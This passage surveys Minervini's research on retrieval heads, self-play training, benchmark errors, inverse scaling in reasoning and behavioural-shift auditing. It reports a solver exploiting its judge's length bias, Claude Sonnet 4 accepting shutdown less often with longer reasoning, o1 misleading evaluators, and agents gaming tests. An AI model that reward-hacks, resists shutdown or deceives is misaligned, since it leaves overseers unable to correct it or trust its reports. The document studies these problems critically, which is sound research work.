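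In *Listen to the Layers*, an outside group (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) compared DeCoRe with its own method on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, all from 2024. On TruthfulQA with Llama, DeCoRe was the strongest of the existing methods tested, scoring nearly 11 points above ordinary decoding and 1.6 points below the group's method.

### LOCOS

DeCoRe finds its retrieval heads by looking for literal copying, but many answers don't appear in the text next to the words of the question. Suppose a long document says that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who lives in Paris. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and add information to the hidden state that makes "Yuki" more likely as the next token. A search for copying misses this head because the token it attends to is not the answer.

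In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) dealt with this by measuring what each head writes as well as where it reads. Their method, LOCOS, multiplies a head's attention to a position by how far the head's output from that position raises the score of the correct answer. It adds up these contributions over the relevant sentence, then subtracts the head's average contribution from an equally long stretch of the surrounding text. In the paper's illustration, LOCOS picks a head that attends weakly to the right words (0.08) but contributes a lot to the answer over one that attends strongly (0.30) but contributes nothing.

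To test the scores, the researchers disabled the top-ranked heads and measured performance on NoLiMa, a benchmark of questions that share few or no words with the relevant sentence. They used ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the 50 heads picked by the strongest earlier method lowered it to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference.

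The comparison with 0.292 somewhat overstates the benefit of measuring what heads write. A control version of LOCOS, which also compared the relevant sentence with the surrounding text but used only attention, lowered the score to 0.148. Much of the improvement on this model therefore comes from comparing parts of the text, and the rest from measuring what heads write. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version was better at finding important heads, but LOCOS was more consistent across the six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. Removing 50 heads chosen by LOCOS brought scores near zero on five of them and to 0.077 on Qwen3-32B.

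As a control, Gema and colleagues also removed heads that pushed just as hard towards the right answer but drew on other parts of the text. Performance stayed near normal, so pushing towards the right answer does not by itself explain why removing the LOCOS heads hurts performance. Without the LOCOS heads, the model could still do arithmetic and recall facts from training, so it does not need these heads for everything.

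The effect carried over to other tasks, though unevenly. On MuSiQue, where questions require facts from several paragraphs, removing the LOCOS heads cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08, but in the Gemma and OLMo models, removing the heads found by the older method hurt performance more. In most of the models, LOCOS heads also matter for literal copying, so they are not used only for harder questions.

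These models are newer than those in the SpARE and DeCoRe experiments, but the largest has 32 billion parameters, and none uses a mixture of experts, a common design in which each token passes through only part of the network. So far, LOCOS is a diagnostic tool that shows which heads a model needs to find facts. The researchers suggest this could help reduce hallucinations, but their experiments only make models worse.

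### Self-play: OpenSIR and SCOPE

SpARE, DeCoRe and LOCOS do not change how a model is trained. Minervini's group has also worked on self-play, in which a model improves by setting itself tasks and solving them. Programs for Go and chess became superhuman through self-play, but they could use the rules of the game to determine who had won. When a model invents a maths problem, it has no known answer to check its solution against.

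*OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025), led by Wai-Chung Kwan, uses agreement among a model's own answers as a substitute for known correct answers. The same model acts as teacher and student, starting from one problem, "What is 1+1?". The teacher writes new problems, the student attempts each several times, and the most common answer becomes the reference. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, then trains the model in both roles. The student is rewarded for matching the reference, while the teacher's reward is highest when about 70% of the attempts agree. The teacher also gets extra reward for problems that need long solutions or differ from earlier ones. Without the reward for variety, the smallest model's average maths score fell from 29.6 to 26.8.

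Agreement only works for questions with one short answer. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, extended self-play to open-ended tasks such as research questions, summaries and plans. Three copies of the same model take part:

- The challenger reads a Wikipedia document and writes a task based on it. It earns most when the solver's answers score about half marks.
- The solver has to answer without seeing that document, by searching Wikipedia for what it needs.
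- The judge reads the document, writes a list of specific criteria for a good answer, and marks the solver's attempts against them. It stays frozen, so training never changes it.

The table compares OpenSIR and SCOPE with reinforcement learning on human-prepared examples, more than 7,000 in OpenSIR's case and about 9,000 in SCOPE's. Scores are averages over seven maths benchmarks for OpenSIR and eight open-ended benchmarks for SCOPE. For OpenSIR, the last column gives the better of two such comparisons.

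| Method and model | Before | After self-play | After training on prepared material |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSIR, Llama-3.2-3B | 25.6 | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| OpenSIR, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 33.1 | 31.8 |
| OpenSIR, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.0 | 54.7 | 51.9 |
| OpenSIR, Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| SCOPE, Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| SCOPE, OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

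SCOPE also improved short factual answers, which were not part of its training, by 8 to 14 points. Part of the gain came from better searching. When Kwan and colleagues gave an early version of the solver a later version's search results, its score rose by 3.6 points on questions that link several facts, but by only 0.6 on simple ones. On the simple questions, the later version did better mainly because it produced better answers from the same evidence.

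A model that marks its own work can reward its own mistakes. In OpenSIR, if the student model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, that mistake becomes the reference answer. Kwan and colleagues measured this by giving 300 generated problems to GPT-5, a much stronger model, whose answers differed from about 30% of the reference answers. Training evidently still works with that much error. But when the researchers included problems on which as few as 10% of attempts agreed, disagreement rose to 58% and almost all of the improvement in maths disappeared.

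In SCOPE, the challenger and solver can learn to exploit the judge. The judge tends to score long answers higher, so without a length penalty the solver wrote longer and longer answers until training collapsed. Qwen3-8B ended at 32.8, below its starting score of 37.7. Without checks that tasks were about the source document, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks, and the final score was 37.4. These failures showed up because a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the open-ended benchmarks. This also means that the gains in the table don't depend only on the judge's own scores.

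The judge's weak point was writing the criteria. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote them with one half the size lowered the average by 2.8 points, because the smaller model often left out specific facts and wrote criteria that any answer on the topic could meet. Changing the size of the model that did the marking changed the average by at most 0.7 points. The checks on tasks don't screen for harmful content, so a challenger could generate medical misinformation and the solver would train on it.

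Neither method has been shown to keep improving models indefinitely through self-play. OpenSIR eventually stopped improving, and SCOPE's gains on Qwen3-8B shrank from 2.0 points in the first round to 0.4 in the sixth. Both papers tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and SCOPE cites the computation required as the reason for not testing larger ones.

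## Testing language models, and his public statements on AI

Researchers judge methods like DeCoRe and SCOPE by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. A faulty benchmark can make a weak model look strong or hide a difference between two good ones. Minervini had already seen this with knowledge graphs, where leaked answers let a trivial program score as well as serious models. Since 2024, he and his colleagues have found other faults in language models and in the benchmarks used to test them.

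### Errors in MMLU

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including history, law and virology. AI companies have long quoted MMLU scores when they release a model. Students collected the questions from free online sources and left little record of how they did it.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each MMLU subject, 5,700 in all. Minervini is the last author. The experts first decided whether the question and its options were clear. If so, they checked that exactly one option was right, and then that it matched the official answer. They looked up each question's original source when they could find it.

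More than 9% of the sampled questions contained errors. Adjusting for the subjects' different sizes gives a lower estimate of 6.49% for the whole of MMLU. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked, and in about a third the official answer was wrong. In college chemistry, software had split some long questions in the wrong place, so that part of the question became option A and the original option D disappeared. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

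Some of these judgements are more reliable than others. Three annotators compared their verdicts in five subjects using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For whether a question had any error, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology. The true figure for virology could therefore differ considerably from 57%, though it would still be very high.

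Gema and colleagues argue that the errors are serious enough to change which model ranks first. Their main example is Llama 3.1 405B, which rises from 16th to first in virology once the faulty questions are removed. But the two ranks aren't comparable, because the first comes from a leaderboard of more than fifty models and the second from a comparison of only ten. Among those ten, Llama was eighth before the questions were removed, and it now shares first place with three other models. With only 43 sound questions left, the gap between first and last is about three questions. The better conclusion is that the virology questions can't distinguish good models from each other, with or without the errors.

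Another ranking change must have a different cause. GPT-4 scores 91% on all the human sexuality questions but only 43% on the sound ones. Since it gets just 9% of all the questions wrong, it could get 57% of the sound ones wrong only if at least five-sixths of the questions were faulty, and no subject has nearly that many. Probably the two scores come from different test runs, or the software misread some of GPT-4's answers.

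The errors may also reveal memorisation. In professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. A model that agrees with a wrong official answer may have seen that answer in training. However, some of the faulty questions are unclear but still have a correct official answer, such as law questions that don't specify the United States. A model could get those right by making the obvious assumption.

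The researchers also had language models look for the errors. The most successful, Claude 3 Opus with access to Wikipedia passages, caught over 80% of them, but it also flagged so many sound questions that its results were of little use without a human check. Those models date from 2024, and much better ones now exist. Small differences near the top of the MMLU scale mean very little, since a model that knew every answer would still lose marks where the official answer is wrong.

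The group had earlier set up its own public ranking. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 open models on 15 tasks and scored factuality (whether an answer is true) separately from faithfulness (whether it sticks to the text or instructions supplied). Training models to follow instructions mostly improved faithfulness but had mixed effects on factuality. One version of Mistral 7B, for example, gained 4.6 points on faithfulness and lost 4.7 on factuality. The models had at most 13 billion parameters and are now well out of date, but the result is a good reason not to reduce hallucination to a single number.

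### Images, clocks and calendars

Tests that use images can have shortcuts too. In composed image retrieval, a system gets a picture and a requested change, such as "show three bottles of soft drink", and must find the picture that fits both. In *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) found that between 32.2% and 83.6% of the queries in four such benchmarks could be solved from the picture or text alone. This count is generous, because it includes any query for which at least one of eleven models placed the target in its top ten this way. The researchers then checked 4,741 of the remaining queries by hand and found only 1,689 well formed. On the cleaned-up version of one benchmark, CIRR, the success rate of the model Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 70.1% to 24.1%.

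*Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025) is a simpler test, and it drew far more attention from the press. It tested whether seven models could tell the time from 62 pictures of analogue clocks. These included plain clocks and clocks with Roman numerals, arrows for hands, or no second hand. The models were also shown full-year calendars for ten years and asked six questions about each, such as which day of the week Christmas or the 153rd day of the year falls on.

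| Model | Clocks read exactly right | Average error in the hour | Calendar questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 22.6% | 1.8 hours | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8.1% | 2.3 hours | 43.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.5% | 2.1 hours | 46.7% |
| o1 | 4.8% | 2.2 hours | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.2-Vision | 3.2% | 3.0 hours | 11.7% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 3.2% | 3.1 hours | 20.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.1 hours | 18.3% |

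Exact match is a strict standard, but most wrong answers were far off. Guessing the hour at random gives an average error of three hours, and the three open models at the bottom of the table did no better. All seven models misread 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, even though these clocks were set exactly on the hour. Only one misread 12:00. Some models tended to give the same time whatever the clock showed. Removing the second hand didn't help.

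OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, was by far the best at calendars but read only three clocks correctly. This suggests that models fail at the two tasks for different reasons. A calendar question is largely arithmetic once the model knows which day the year starts on, and o1 was good at arithmetic. On a clock question, reasoning can't correct the answer if the model can't identify where the hands are pointing. Some of the other models did much better on famous dates than on the 153rd day of the year, perhaps because they had memorized which weekday Christmas fell on in a given year.

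The university announced a success rate on clocks of less than a quarter, which fits Gemini's 22.6%. Some press reports gave 38.7%, which is higher than any model's clock score in the paper. It matches 24 clocks out of 62, so it may come from another model's attempt at the same pictures. The test is small, and with 14 clocks right out of 62, Gemini's true success rate on clocks like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 34%. Saxena and colleagues call the study preliminary, and all seven models are now several generations old. The study is good evidence that the leading models of early 2025 had a surprising weakness, but it doesn't show whether the models of late 2026 still have it.

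### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Language models usually give better answers when they use more computation to answer a question, known as test-time compute. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where extra computation makes their answers worse. Most of the authors were at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. Minervini commented on the draft and helped with the writing, so the study is much less his own work than the MMLU and clock studies.

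The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they asked the model for more or less reasoning, with limits for some models of up to about 16,000 tokens. In the second, they collected five answers to each question without mentioning length, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on three main kinds of task:

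- **Counting with distractions.** The prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly everything right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% with irrelevant mathematics and to about 80% with irrelevant code as it reasoned for longer.
- **Predicting students' grades.** The model sees how much a student studies, sleeps and so on. Study time is the best predictor by some distance, but with longer reasoning several models gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing the model a few students with their real grades largely fixed this.
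- **Logic puzzles.** The model has to work out from a list of clues which person has which job, house or pet. When models chose their own length, their longest answers were less accurate than their shortest, and often full of second-guessing.

OpenAI's o3 was better at ignoring distractions in the counting task, but it could mistake a simple question for a famous problem. One question states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but o3 often tried to solve the well-known birthday problem instead. It did better when the researchers added more irrelevant material, apparently because the birthday problem was then harder to recognise.

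Several of the largest drops appeared when models chose how long to reason. DeepSeek R1, for example, went from 70% to 30% on the counting task with five distractions. These drops are the weaker evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes, because a model that is confused by a question will probably write more about it. Asking the model for longer reasoning largely avoids this problem, and Opus 4 still got worse at counting under those conditions, so the effect is real for some models and tasks. It is unclear how often it matters in ordinary use, because the researchers designed most of the tasks to expose particular faults, and longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

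Better training may also remove the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes the same decline in models that answer questions about sound. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised excess, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 77.1%. The peak came at only 35 to 40 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about models that write thousands.

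The result that matters most for AI safety concerns self-preservation. The researchers used an existing set of multiple-choice questions, including one about whether the model is okay with its developers' plan to unplug it now that they have built a better assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning, but in only 47% with the most reasoning. In its longer answers, it wrote that it was reluctant to lose the chance to help people, and it often questioned whether that preference was real or simulated. Acceptance rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1.

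This is weak evidence of danger. Gema and colleagues ran 15 safety tests and focused on this one because its pattern was clear, while most of the others showed no change or only noise. When researchers pick the clearest result from many, some of its clarity may be luck. Choosing a test answer about being shut down is also very different from resisting a shutdown. The paper's advice that developers should run safety tests at several lengths of reasoning is better supported, because a model can give different answers at each.

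### Detecting changes in a model's behaviour

A model can also change after testing, when its developer updates it. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a statistical test for this that needs no access to the model's internals. An auditor sends the same prompts to the old and new versions, and a program scores each reply for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The test then works like a series of bets that the two versions differ. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and after each prompt the stake is multiplied by

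(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here b and b′ are the scores of the old and new replies, and φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how to tell the versions apart. The tolerance ε is the largest change the auditor will ignore. If the behaviour has changed by no more than ε, the bettor can't expect to make money and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. An auditor who raises the alarm at 20 units therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the test runs.

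The researchers tried the test on models whose safety training they had deliberately undone. It usually needed only hundreds of prompts to detect the change. Even for the altered versions of Llama 3 that behaved most like the original, it detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. Its main limitation is that it detects only changes in the behaviour the auditor scores, so an auditor who measures toxicity won't notice that a model has become worse at medicine.

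### The article on o1

In November 2024 Minervini, Edoardo Ponti and Nikolay Malkin wrote an article about OpenAI's o1 for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. The University of Edinburgh's website carries the article under the title *AI that mimics human problem solving big advance*. Unlike the papers above, it is commentary and reports no new experiments.

The three men were interested in o1 but not awed by it. They pointed out that chain-of-thought reasoning was already familiar, and that several groups had found in 2022 that models could do it without special training. They thought OpenAI's contribution might be doing it on a larger scale, but they couldn't say exactly how, because OpenAI had not published the method.

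Their main complaint was that users could not examine o1's reasoning before it answered. An answer could look right and come with a plausible explanation, yet be fundamentally flawed. Researchers on the inverse-scaling study later had the same problem with OpenAI's o3-mini. They could read the reasoning of Claude and DeepSeek R1 and see them getting distracted, but they had no access to o3-mini's reasoning. When it got worse on one of the safety tests, they could only report the decline. Reasoning models do not require this secrecy, so it was OpenAI's choice. Visible reasoning is still only a partial remedy, because the steps a model writes down may not be what produced its answer.

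Another objection in the article was that users could not inspect, edit or specify the facts behind an answer. This was fair for facts o1 had learned in training, but too strong as a general claim, because users can put facts in the prompt, and language models mostly follow supplied text even when it contradicts their training. Minervini's own group had published SpARE the month before, but it requires access to a model's internals, so it would not have helped o1 users.

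The article reported that some researchers were worried about misuse by cyber-criminals. That worry has proved justified, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both since reported that hackers used their models to help with attacks. The article called for strict safeguards, but one company's safeguards can't stop an attacker from switching to an open model that anyone can download and alter.

The last risk in the article was that o1 could intentionally mislead people, which OpenAI had found in its own evaluation. Developers and outside testers have since documented AI agents gaming the tests meant to check their work, a related problem that doesn't always involve deception.

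According to the article, versions of o1 still struggled with some mathematical problems that a capable 12-year-old could solve. That remark is now out of date, because in July 2025, eight months after the article, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.
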